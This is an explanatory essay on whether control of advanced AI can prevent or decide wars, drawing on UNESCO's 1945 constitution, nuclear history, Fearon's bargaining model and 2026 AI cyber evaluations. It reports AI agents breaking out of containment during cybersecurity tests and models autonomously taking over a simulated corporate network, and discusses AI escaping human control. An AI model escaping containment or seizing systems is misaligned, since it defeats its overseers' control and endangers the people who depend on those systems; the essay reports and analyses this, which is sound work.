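# Can controlling advanced AI shape war and the "defences of peace"?

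## What are the "defences of peace", and what would it mean to control advanced AI?

Advanced AI means general-purpose artificial intelligence systems at or near the current best, and their expected successors. Many people now believe that control of these systems will decide future wars or could prevent them, but they disagree about what control means. Some want their own country to stay ahead of every rival, some want rivals to accept common limits, and others care most that people, not machines, decide whether to use force. The phrase "defences of peace" comes from the 1945 founding document of UNESCO, the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, where it referred to schools, books and ideas rather than weapons.

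### The sentence of 1945

In the preamble to UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1945), governments declared that "wars begin in the minds of men" and that people must therefore build "the defences of peace" there too. They blamed war on peoples' ignorance of each other's lives, which led to suspicion and mistrust. They said the war that had just ended was also caused by a doctrine of unequal races, which had displaced the belief in equal human dignity. Governments signed the constitution in London on 16 November 1945, and it took effect on 4 November 1946.

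According to *The Creation of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (Krill de Capello, 2009), two conferences produced the text. The Allied education ministers, many of them in exile, met in London between 1942 and 1945, and the founding conference followed from 1 to 16 November 1945. On its opening day, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, asked the delegates whether wars did not, after all, begin in the minds of men. The October 1985 issue of the *UNESCO Courier*, the organisation's magazine, credited the finished sentence to Archibald MacLeish, the American poet and Librarian of Congress.

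The delegates also had technology in mind. They had set out to found an organisation for education and culture only, but added science to its name during the conference. Howard Brabyn, who edited the Courier's English edition, had little doubt that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki three months earlier influenced that decision. The delegates did not think that learning alone would keep the peace. The French delegate René Cassin warned on the last day that "knowledge without morality can only result in barbarism", and the Courier's editorial forty years later noted that educated men, including doctors, had committed the crimes of the war.

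The passage of UNESCO's constitution that matters most for plans about AI comes a few lines after the sentence about the "defences of peace". It says that a peace based only on governments' political and economic arrangements could not win the "unanimous, lasting and sincere support of the peoples of the world", and that peace must rest on the "intellectual and moral solidarity of mankind" if it is not to fail.

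That is a challenge to any purely technical plan for peace, such as capping the number of chips, securing a lead in models or fitting a safety catch to a weapon. All of these measures are arrangements of governments. Two states that fear and despise each other before they adopt one will still do so afterwards, and either may look for a way round it or reach for a different weapon. On 13 November 1945, in the week of the signing, atomic scientists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, one of the sites that had built the bomb, stated that it "must be controlled", according to Inkstick, a magazine on security. Other scientists there asked 154 leaders in science, culture and politics for their opinion of a world government. They were looking for an arrangement strong enough to control the weapon. UNESCO's founders, by contrast, doubted that any arrangement would last by itself, though by writing "exclusively"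 they stopped short of calling treaties useless.

They may also have been wrong about what keeps the peace. *Wasn't Attlee wrong?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the Cold War powers gave up neither their ambitions nor their bases, prepared for nuclear war, and thereby avoided it. They did so through deterrence, which means dissuading an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh any gain. Between nuclear powers, deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. The post concedes that there were close calls, such as the false missile alarm that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov chose not to believe in 1983, and that nobody can observe how the alternative would have gone. The objection has force, but deterrence also works in the minds of the people who decide on war, through fear instead of solidarity. Anyone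 planning to secure peace by controlling AI therefore needs to explain how the plan would change those people's decisions, whichever side is right.

### Three kinds of control, three things to shape

Unilateral control means that one state or coalition holds a lead or monopoly in advanced AI. Its advocates often focus on compute, the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI. Under agreed limits, rivals accept the same or matching restrictions on building or using AI. Such limits are a form of arms control, which covers all agreed restraints on weapons, including caps, bans, rules on use and exchanges of information. Human command means that people make the decisions to use force and machines carry them out. Autonomous weapons are the hard case for human command because, once activated, they select and attack targets without further human action.

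Success at one of these does not bring the others. American companies build many of the most capable models, yet Ben Hayum's *Sovereign Agents*, a study for the Center for a New American Security in Washington, reports that four of them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, revealed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had broken out of containment while undergoing cybersecurity tests. These were not weapons, but a state that fielded such systems would have a lead without reliable command. Agreed limits may not bring command either. If the United States and China capped the compute that each may use for training, and both complied fully, they could still give their existing models the authority to fire. Human command was close to complete in the Second World War, when people aimed and released nearly every weapon, but it gave no side a monopoly and did not bring the enemies to agree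 on limits.

"Shaping war" is just as loose. It can mean affecting whether wars start, how armies fight them, or who wins. In 1945 the Allies won a war that nobody had managed to prevent. Deterrence may have kept the United States and the Soviet Union from starting a war with each other, but if it had failed, the fighting would have been intolerable and neither side would have won in any meaningful sense. A rule that an officer must approve every strike could improve how an army fights by sparing civilians, but it would not prevent the government from invading a neighbour or ensure that it won.

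So a person can be right that AI will matter to war and still be wrong about its effect on peace. A general who wants faster targeting is concerned with who wins, and a diplomat who wants to ban autonomous weapons may be concerned only with how armies fight. Both can call their aim control of military AI, but neither has yet addressed whether the war begins.

### The claim as an argument

Set out in full, the claim that controlling advanced AI could supply the defences of peace needs four premises:

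1. Advanced AI will be decisive in war.
2. Somebody can control it.
3. That control reaches the causes of war.
4. Whoever has the control will use it for peace.

This argument is an assembly. Different people hold its parts, for different reasons, and some who hold one part reject another.

Vladimir Putin is the most famous proponent of the premise that AI will be decisive. In September 2017 he told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Greg Allen, who discussed the speech in CNN's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), expected AI research to change military technology as much as aircraft and nuclear weapons had. But several rival powers acquired both of those technologies, which weakens the case that leading in AI would let one country rule. The businessman Elon Musk took the race for AI as seriously as Putin did, but replied to him that national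 competition for superiority in AI was the most likely cause of a third world war. He feared an arms race, in which rivals quickly build up military capability in response to each other.

People who say that AI can be controlled mostly mean control through agreed limits or human command. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said at the end of November 2026 that AI had brought the world to a "tipping point" and hoped for a global agreement. In July, an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war gathered more than 200 participants near Rome and called for global safeguards. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026) describes their central worry as AI escaping human control.

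Two features of AI obstruct both the treaty and the monopoly. First, AI is dual use, meaning that the same technology serves civilian and military purposes, so limiting one use also limits the other. Second, some developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests the most capable systems, found that two recent open-weight models matched the best closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

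UNESCO's founders would have disputed the premise that controlling advanced AI affects the causes of war. If wars come from mistrust and doctrines of superiority, a lead in AI does not change those causes unless whoever holds it uses AI to influence people's minds directly. If wars come instead from calculations about power, or from fear of a rival's future strength, controlling a powerful technology does affect the causes, but it could as easily make them worse as better. Advocates of this premise must therefore have some theory of why wars happen, but few state it.

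An older example of trust in the controller is Winston Churchill's speech of March 1946, which Teaching American History reprints as *Sinews of Peace (Iron Curtain)*. Churchill told an American audience that primacy in power brings an "accountability to the future". He was urging a duty on the United States, then the only nuclear power, but the premise requires a prediction that the leading state will use its lead to keep the peace, under this government and the next.

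The word "control" is also ambiguous. The premise that the controller has good intentions assumes a single controller, which exists only under unilateral control. Under agreed limits, power stays divided among the parties, and the outcome depends on whether they keep their word. Under human command, each army has its own commander, including the aggressor's. Someone who cites treaties to show that control is possible, and then a benevolent leader to show that it is beneficial, is describing two different kinds of control. The argument must show that the same kind of control is both possible and beneficial.

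### What the best systems can do at the end of 2026

Whether advanced AI will be decisive in war depends on many abilities, from planning to intelligence analysis. The most detailed public evidence concerns cyber operations, in which one side breaks into another's computer networks to spy or sabotage. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) that two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated network without human help. The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and its designers spent five months on it without deliberately including a way in. The models were told only to gain administrative control of the research systems. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra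 and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which cites AISI's technical report. For an armed service, the low price may matter as much as the skill, because it can afford to try such attacks against many targets.

AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thinks the models can probably do more than they showed. But several features of the test made the models' task easier. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The test is therefore good evidence that a model can move through a protected network alone, but poor evidence about whether it can get in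 from outside or past an alert security team. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expresses the same reservation in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", Help Net Security adds, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

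Tests on real software and hardware show a similar trend, with a clearer upper limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model solved 39% of hard challenges, against 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite". Industrial control systems, which run power stations and waterworks, are an obvious wartime target. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, completed AISI's simulated attack on such a system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that, based on preliminary tests, it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" on its internal cyber capability scale. It had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at "High", the level below. By OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can find and exploit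 previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

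## Would a lead in advanced AI let one state decide or prevent wars?

Skill at breaking into computer networks would help any army but would not decide a war by itself. People who want their own country to lead in advanced AI expect far more from it. They think the leading state will soon be so far ahead in every branch of military power that its rivals will either lose their wars or not dare to start them.

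### Who makes the case

Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. But in the same talk he called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly in AI, and promised that a leading Russia would share its knowledge with the whole world, as Meyer reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017). He also expected machines to settle wars, saying that once one side's drones had destroyed the other's, the loser would have "no other choice but to surrender", according to AIwire's *Putin* (2017).

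Gregory Allen, defending the remark for CNN, wrote that national security leaders in the United States, China and elsewhere increasingly shared Putin's view, though no head of state had put it so frankly before. The view was still current in June 2026, when a contributor to Small Wars Journal wrote that Putin "may well be proven right", which made the incentive for states to dominate AI "existential". Officials who hold this view will spend money and take risks because of it, whether or not it is true.

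In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The level needed depends on the rivals. According to EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that could have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination also takes more than the power to destroy. Russia and the United States can each destroy the other, so neither can dominate the other.

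Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest military version of the argument in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He argues that a state with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than the smartest people, could run billions of automated scientists and engineers day and night, and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would build more factories, and the economy might grow by tens of per cent a year. His example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which he puts the American-led coalition 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and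 that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself fast enough.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that an "entente" of democracies secure the supply chain for AI, keep advanced chips from adversaries and gain military superiority, then offer a share of the benefits to countries that joined. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In it, Amodei likened a war between a nation without such AI and one whose military had it to a war between mice and humans. He added that the gap might widen because each generation of AI can help design the next. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later that year, he imagined 100 million of these geniuses, with ten million assigned to military strategy, ten million to drone manufacture and ten million to weapons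 research. He suggested that even a country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing American Marines of the Second World War.

Three years would be a long lead in AI. On the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, even open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. So the comparison with swordsmen depends on a lead that nobody has yet had, or on AI improving itself so fast that a lead of months has the effect of one of years.

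### From a lead in AI to a lead in arms

A leading state would first gain faster weapons research. Automated engineers could design missiles, sensors and drones faster than any ministry could read the designs. But the state would still have to build and test each weapon, fix its faults and set up a production line. Shipyards take years to build a submarine, however good the design. In the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition used weapons that its members had tested over decades and owned in large numbers. It still spent five months moving them into place and more than five weeks bombing before its ground offensive. A state that had invented its best weapons only a year earlier would have few of them and few crews who knew how to use them.

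Aschenbrenner concedes that "many frictions" could slow things down, but answers that robots will do the building. Existing factories would still have to make the first robots, and the country with the best models may not have the best factories. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Charles Ferguson (2026) rates American AI as the most advanced in the world but judges that the United States has fallen far behind China and others in making semiconductors, robots, drones and batteries.

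Cyber attack is the route that current evidence supports best, because it needs hardly any factories. Aschenbrenner expects "superhuman hacking" that could shut down the armed forces of a state without superintelligence. But OpenAI's models took over the AI Security Institute's simulated network with no human defenders watching, whereas a state at war would have defenders who react. Once an attack exposes a flaw, engineers can repair it, disconnect the system or go back to radios and paper. Russian hackers knocked out thousands of modems on the Viasat satellite network as the invasion of Ukraine began in February 2022. Ukrainian forces lost communications they relied on, but they switched to other links and kept fighting. A better hacker could do more damage on the first day, but the attacker would still have to turn a few days of confusion into a permanent gain before the enemy recovered.

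None of this is decisive against a nuclear power unless the leading state can also eliminate its rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably do this. In his scenario, better sensors and analysis would locate mobile missile launchers and even the quietest submarines, and millions of mouse-sized drones would infiltrate and sabotage the weapons. Amodei suggests AI might also manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also treats a "wonder weapon" that disables enemy command systems as a real possibility.

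Destroying all of a rival's launchers is hard even for an attacker who is likely to destroy any given one. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others. On average five survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.6%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each launcher. In reality the chances are linked, because one new sensor might expose every launcher at once, and one fault in it might leave many of them hidden. The attacker could not be sure how well the sensor had worked until the strike was under way, and even one surviving missile submarine would carry enough warheads to destroy many cities.

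Amodei writes that this may not be feasible, but that the stakes are too high for democracies to rely on their deterrent against a more capable AI. That is sensible advice for a defender, but the same doubt gives an attacker a reason to hold back, because a government needs to be nearly certain of success before it tries to disarm a nuclear rival.

Missile defence could in principle intercept whatever survived. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies intercepted "99%" of about 300 weapons, and he imagines robot factories turning out thousands of interceptors for every missile. But more than half of the Iranian weapons were drones, most of them slow, and all the weapons carried conventional explosives. If even one in a hundred warheads gets through in a nuclear attack, it may destroy a city, whereas a conventional warhead would only damage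 it. Rivals can also add warheads and decoys, or use weapons that avoid the defences altogether. Putin presented Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo and gliding warheads in 2018 as an answer to American missile defence, when no one had yet built the kind of defence Aschenbrenner describes.

Amodei thinks that millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by a powerful AI and all coordinated by an even more powerful one, could be an unbeatable army. The war in Ukraine shows how large drone forces can become, but it also counts against Putin's forecast that a side whose drones were destroyed would have to surrender. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), a study of the human side of unmanned war, cites an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month in 2023. Ukraine did not surrender, and its president set a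 goal of producing a million drones the following year.

Armed services are also slow to adopt what their countries invent. In an interview with the Carnegie Council in about 2024, Paul Scharre, a former American soldier and Pentagon analyst, said that the best independent estimates put AI at about 1% of American military spending. The share has probably changed since, but the causes he gave remain. Budgets mostly repeat the previous year's, and procurement offices are used to ordering bombers rather than buying from the commercial firms that make AI. In 1960 the Defense Department paid for 36% of the world's research and development and could steer technology, but by the time of the interview its share had fallen to 3%. Scharre therefore counts institutions, along with data, chips and talent, among the four things that determine who gains power from AI.

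The drone figures support his view. According to Ferguson, the Pentagon planned in December 2025 to raise production to 300,000 drones by 2027, roughly a twentieth of what Ukraine makes. Ukraine expects to make ten million in 2026, and Chinese manufacturers between eight and 15 million, though many of these are civilian. He also credits China with the best software for controlling swarms. The country that leads in AI models is therefore not yet the one that leads in the machines those models would control.

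Keeping an invader out takes much less than a decisive strategic advantage. A defender has to make the invader's losses outweigh its gains, which doesn't require finding every submarine or sinking every ship. Cheap drones and good intelligence help with that, and Amodei names Ukraine and Taiwan as democracies that AI could help to defend. A lead in AI might therefore prevent some wars of conquest long before it gave anyone a decisive advantage, provided that the defender had the weapons in place and the attacker took them seriously.

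### Quick victories that did not come

Michael O'Hanlon, in Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war*, warns that wars often begin when an aggressor expects a rapid and fairly easy victory, based in part on new technology. Germany trusted its railways and industry in 1914, but lost after four years and ten million deaths. Hitler, who had just beaten France quickly, sent his army deep into the Soviet Union without winter coats. Theorists of air power expected bombing to terrorise populations into submission, but it failed to do so in Britain and Germany. The United States expected helicopters and heavy bombing to defeat the Viet Cong, and later expected precision weapons to make the 2003 invasion of Iraq easy. Putin probably expected Ukraine in 2022 to go almost as smoothly as Crimea had in 2014.

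O'Hanlon fears that AI will encourage more theories of this kind, because it speeds up attacks on an enemy's command systems and so seems to offer a way to remove the enemy's leaders all at once. He concludes that a partial advantage in AI will not make war easy or victory predictable.

He chose his cases to illustrate a warning, and he admits that rapid victories sometimes happen, so his list does not show how often confident attackers fail. Aschenbrenner could also reply that he means total superiority, not a partial advantage. But leaders cannot tell before a war which of the two they have, and the generals of 1914 did not think their advantage was partial.

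Even Aschenbrenner's favourite example, the 1991 Gulf War, did not end the conflict with Iraq. The coalition achieved its aim of expelling Iraq from Kuwait, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power. American and British aircraft patrolled Iraqi skies for the next 12 years, and in 2003 the United States invaded. The regime fell within weeks, but the war went on for years. A technological lead decided the battles both times, but it did not settle who would govern Iraq or whether Iraqis would accept that government.

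### What the American atomic monopoly achieved

From the summer of 1945 until the Soviet test of 29 August 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. If sole control of a revolutionary technology lets a state decide or prevent wars, there should be evidence of it from those four years.

In June 1948 Stalin blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States was then the only nuclear power, which suggests that the bomb did not deter him from a serious challenge. President Truman sent B-29s to Britain, the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The Americans and British supplied the city by air for almost a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have deterred him from shooting down the transport planes, or he may simply not have wanted another war so soon after losing more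 than 20 million people, but nobody can separate these explanations.

The American atomic monopoly had no visible effect in China. The United States supported the Nationalist government with money and weapons, but the Communists drove it from the mainland, and Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic on 1 October 1949, a month after the monopoly ended. American leaders did not think the outcome was worth an atomic war, and Mao's armies had few suitable targets for the bomb. The Soviet Union also tightened its control over eastern Europe in these years, most openly when Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

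The bomb reassured western European governments while the United States was sending most of its soldiers home, and the Soviet army did not march west. It remains uncertain whether Stalin would have attacked without the American nuclear monopoly, so it is unclear how much the monopoly did to prevent a war.

The Americans may have had a decisive strategic advantage and declined to use it, or they may never have had one. They had only about 50 bombs in the middle of 1948, and the Soviet Union had survived far greater destruction in 1941 and 1942. Bostrom also stresses human caution. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* summarises his reasoning that people hesitate to stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. He contends that many of the factors that restrain people would not restrain an artificial system. As long as people decide, their caution counts against the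 claim that a lead will settle wars, because they may hold the advantage and never dare to use it.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another change its behaviour or face force. Nuclear states got their way about one time in five, and states without nuclear weapons about one time in three. After allowing for other differences and for possible bias in which disputes lead to threats, Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons do not make such threats more likely to succeed, though they did not deny that the weapons deter attacks. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), however, Matthew Kroenig found that among nuclear-armed states, the one with the larger arsenal wins crises more often. The two studies use different samples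 and definitions of winning, and neither could include governments that gave way quietly before anyone made a threat.

In 1957, Henry Kissinger explained that a threat to use strategic nuclear weapons lacked credibility because it risked Armageddon (Niall Ferguson, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, 2026). The United States went on to look for smaller options.

Advocates of an AI lead can argue that the atomic monopoly may understate what an AI monopoly could extract from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that threats work best when the threatening state can seize what it wants and can do so without serious consequences for itself. Nuclear weapons fail on both counts, because they destroy the prize and invite horror or retaliation. A drone army could occupy a port, and a cyber attack could shut down one power station for an hour as a demonstration. If AI lets its owner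 use force in small, cheap and deniable ways, conventional superiority would be a better comparison than the atomic monopoly. The United States had that superiority in Vietnam and again in Iraq. It won most of the battles but could not obtain the political settlement it wanted with the lives and money it was willing to commit.

### Fast strikes and slow results in 2026

The war with Iran, which the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, is the closest thing to a test with current technology. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed in March that they were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data. He said the tools cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but people still made the final decision on what to strike.

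That is good evidence that American forces used AI in targeting. It is weaker evidence of how much difference AI made, because planners can prepare target lists for years before a war, and a first day's total also depends on how many aircraft and missiles were in range. The total does not show whether each target was the right one.

The political result looked very different from the opening day. The attack "expanded into a region-wide conflagration", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Future of American Strategy Essays*. Charles Ferguson, writing in June, called it a war that the United States "ultimately lost" and should have won. This is one critic's view, and elsewhere in the same essay he describes a stalemate that amounts to a strategic victory for Iran. Either way, the country he credits with the world's most advanced AI did not get what it wanted from a far weaker opponent.

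He blames the American armed forces, not the technology, because they depended on a few very expensive crewed ships and aircraft and lacked large numbers of AI-enabled drones. With tens of thousands of these drones a day, he argues, they could have found many more Iranian launchers and speedboats and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open. He rejects the view that drones favour small countries, and holds that, all else being equal, AI strongly favours large powers. But all else was not equal in 2026, and his evidence is a hypothetical version of the war. Even in that version, the drones destroy weapons and protect shipping, and he does not explain how they would have made Iran's government accept American terms or replaced it with one that would.

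Ukraine offers a longer record of how AI affects the fighting itself. Ferguson reports that Ukrainian forces identify targets almost in real time from satellite images, drone video, hacked security cameras and mobile phones, and that they hit nearly 180,000 targets in May 2026 alone. That count comes from Ukraine's own command, which has reason to overstate it. He attributes 70 to 80% of Russian casualties to drones, and estimates that Russia loses 35,000 soldiers a month and recruits about 29,000. Yet after more than four years, neither Russia, the larger country, nor Ukraine, which had the better drones, had won. By Ferguson's account, AI helped Ukraine stop the invasion but had not made Russia's government abandon it.

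### Would the leader keep the peace?

If the obstacles are removed and one state or coalition gains the power to overcome all others, whether that prevents wars depends on what it chooses to do.

The argument that one dominant power can keep the peace is old, and its usual examples are Rome and nineteenth-century Britain. On this view, other states will not fight the strongest one for first place if they have no hope of winning, and it can stop smaller states from fighting each other. Aschenbrenner holds that peace and freedom today depend on American preeminence. He wants the United States to lead in superintelligence and then impose safety rules on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear weapons by offering help with civilian nuclear power in return for promises not to build bombs. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

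The nuclear example supports him less than he thinks, because two rivals with a shared interest, rather than one victor, wrote the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted it together in the 1960s, when each could already destroy the other.

The years after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal, are a closer test. Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), counted the country at war in 13 of the first 22. The great powers did not fight each other in that period, which is the benefit defenders of dominance care about most. But the United States repeatedly fought smaller states, partly because no one could stop it.

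In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant preferred separate states, even with the danger of war between them, to one power that absorbed the rest and became a universal monarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so such an empire would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He wanted a federation of free states that renounced war with each other and kept their own governments.

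Amodei's coalition sounds closer to Kant's federation than to his monarchy. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he promises that members would keep full authority over their own affairs, defend each other and reject AI-powered repression. Countries less naturally aligned could join if they met the standards, and ideally the entire world would. The resemblance to Kant's federation does not extend to the coalition's treatment of outsiders. Members would deny chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries, and would aim to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. Governments outside the coalition would see a military alliance whose stated purpose was to stay stronger than them.

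Kant expected a universal monarchy to fall apart, but advanced AI makes that less likely. As Amodei points out, autocrats have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to be as cruel as they are told to be. A robot army would carry out those orders, and a ruler could use surveillance to find opponents before they organised. Aschenbrenner makes the same point about dictators. An elected president who decided not to leave office could use the same tools.

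Amodei takes this risk seriously. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that they could leave "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", allowing a handful of people to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He proposes banning the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and having courts and legislatures oversee such weapons, perhaps with a legal panel that could switch them off.

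Critics doubt that the people he would entrust with the lead deserve it. A writer in Current Affairs accuses him of refining a terrible power and handing it to the world's most lethal armed forces when their commander-in-chief had just invaded one country and was trying to starve another. The physicist Max Tegmark makes a non-political objection in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security, chiefly because nobody knows how to control the systems the race would produce. If Tegmark is right, the winner of the race would not get to decide how to use its advantage.

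Supporters answer that the alternative to a democratic lead is an authoritarian one, but that is true only if someone must lead by a wide margin. Several powers might stay roughly level, and Charles Ferguson thinks the United States and China could still enforce some peace between them if they cooperated. Amodei replies that such a balance could leave each autocracy free to crush its own people for good. He may be right, but his argument is about freedom within states and leaves open the possibility that a balance would keep the peace between them.

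The coalition would also have to hold together. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares Aschenbrenner's 2024 predictions with later events and finds the predictions more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. He notes that commercial deals and looser export controls departed from the tight security response Aschenbrenner had expected.

A related worry, raised by the contributor to Small Wars Journal, is that AI gives corporations an opportunity to subvert representative government. Amodei argues that AI firms lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and that much of what they would need to do to seize power is illegal. But he also cites the East India Company, a business that came to rule much of India, and he wants checks on both companies and governments. He points to an independent trust meant to hold Anthropic to its mission. Outsiders may want more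 than that from a supplier with a stake in the outcome. The Decoder reports that critics point to Anthropic's $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

Most of these safeguards protect the citizens of the leading state. An American court might stop an unlawful order to use drones in Ohio, but it would not have the same grounds to stop a lawful order to invade another country. Amodei hopes for an international taboo on the worst offensive uses of autonomous weapons, and would treat some of them as crimes against humanity. A state or coalition strong enough to overcome all others would respect that taboo only by choice, because no one else could enforce it.

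## Would a race for that lead make war more likely?

If a state tries to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals can race to keep up, look for a bargain, or attack before they fall too far behind. Musk feared that such a race would lead to a world war, but states have competed over railways, computers and space rockets without going to war over them, so the danger must come from something more specific than rivalry.

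### Why states fight when a bargain would be cheaper

War destroys lives and property. If two governments agree on how a war would probably end, they could accept that result in advance and both avoid the losses of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon called their failure to do so the central puzzle about war. He thought several familiar explanations left it unsolved. For example, the lack of a world government means that nobody stops states from fighting, but it does not explain why they would choose war over a settlement that spares both sides those losses.

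Suppose A and B dispute a territory worth 100, which the winner of a war would take whole. A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and whoever wins, each side would suffer losses worth 10. Fighting is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to A on average, and 40 − 10 = 30 to B. A would rather have any share above 50 than fight, and B any share above 30, so both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70. In general, if p is A's chance of winning, and a and b are the two sides' losses from war as fractions of the territory's value, both prefer any split that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, so the more destructive a war would be, the more room there is for agreement.

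In this model, a lead in AI changes the terms of the bargain without necessarily causing a war. If new weapons raised A's chance of winning to 0.9, the range would move to between 80 and 100, and B would have to give up more land. A fall in the cost of war is more dangerous because it narrows the range. If robots replaced soldiers and each side's cost fell from 10 to 2, the original range would shrink to between 58 and 62, and a small misjudgement could lead to an offer outside it. In *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a LessWrong contributor expects advanced AI to have this effect because software costs almost nothing to copy and leaders may believe that they can keep a war in cyberspace.

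Under these assumptions, there is always a range of bargains that both sides would prefer to war, so Fearon looked for reasons rational leaders might fail to reach one. He found three: private information that each side has reason to distort, commitment problems, and stakes that can't be divided.

### Secrets

Suppose B has a secret weapon and puts its own chance of winning at 0.7, while A still puts its own at 0.6. A now insists on at least 50 and B on at least 60, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. B could tell A about the weapon, but weak states boast too, so A has little reason to believe it. B could try to prove that the weapon exists, but the proof might show A how to defend itself.

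Fearon illustrates this with the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese army. Japan was willing to compromise but could not correct that opinion. The Russians would have dismissed Japan's claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

AI is likely to make this problem worse. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. They add that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Cyber weapons are especially hard to reveal, since a target that learns of a flaw can repair it. So two governments could each have good reason to think they are the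 stronger one.

AI could also help governments assess threats more accurately. It can search satellite images for troop movements, and it might be less likely than a frightened minister to misread them. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a possible conflict between people and AI systems, and recommends investing in better ways to measure AI capabilities. Better measurement should also help two rival states, provided both trust the results and the measurements cover the systems their armed forces use.

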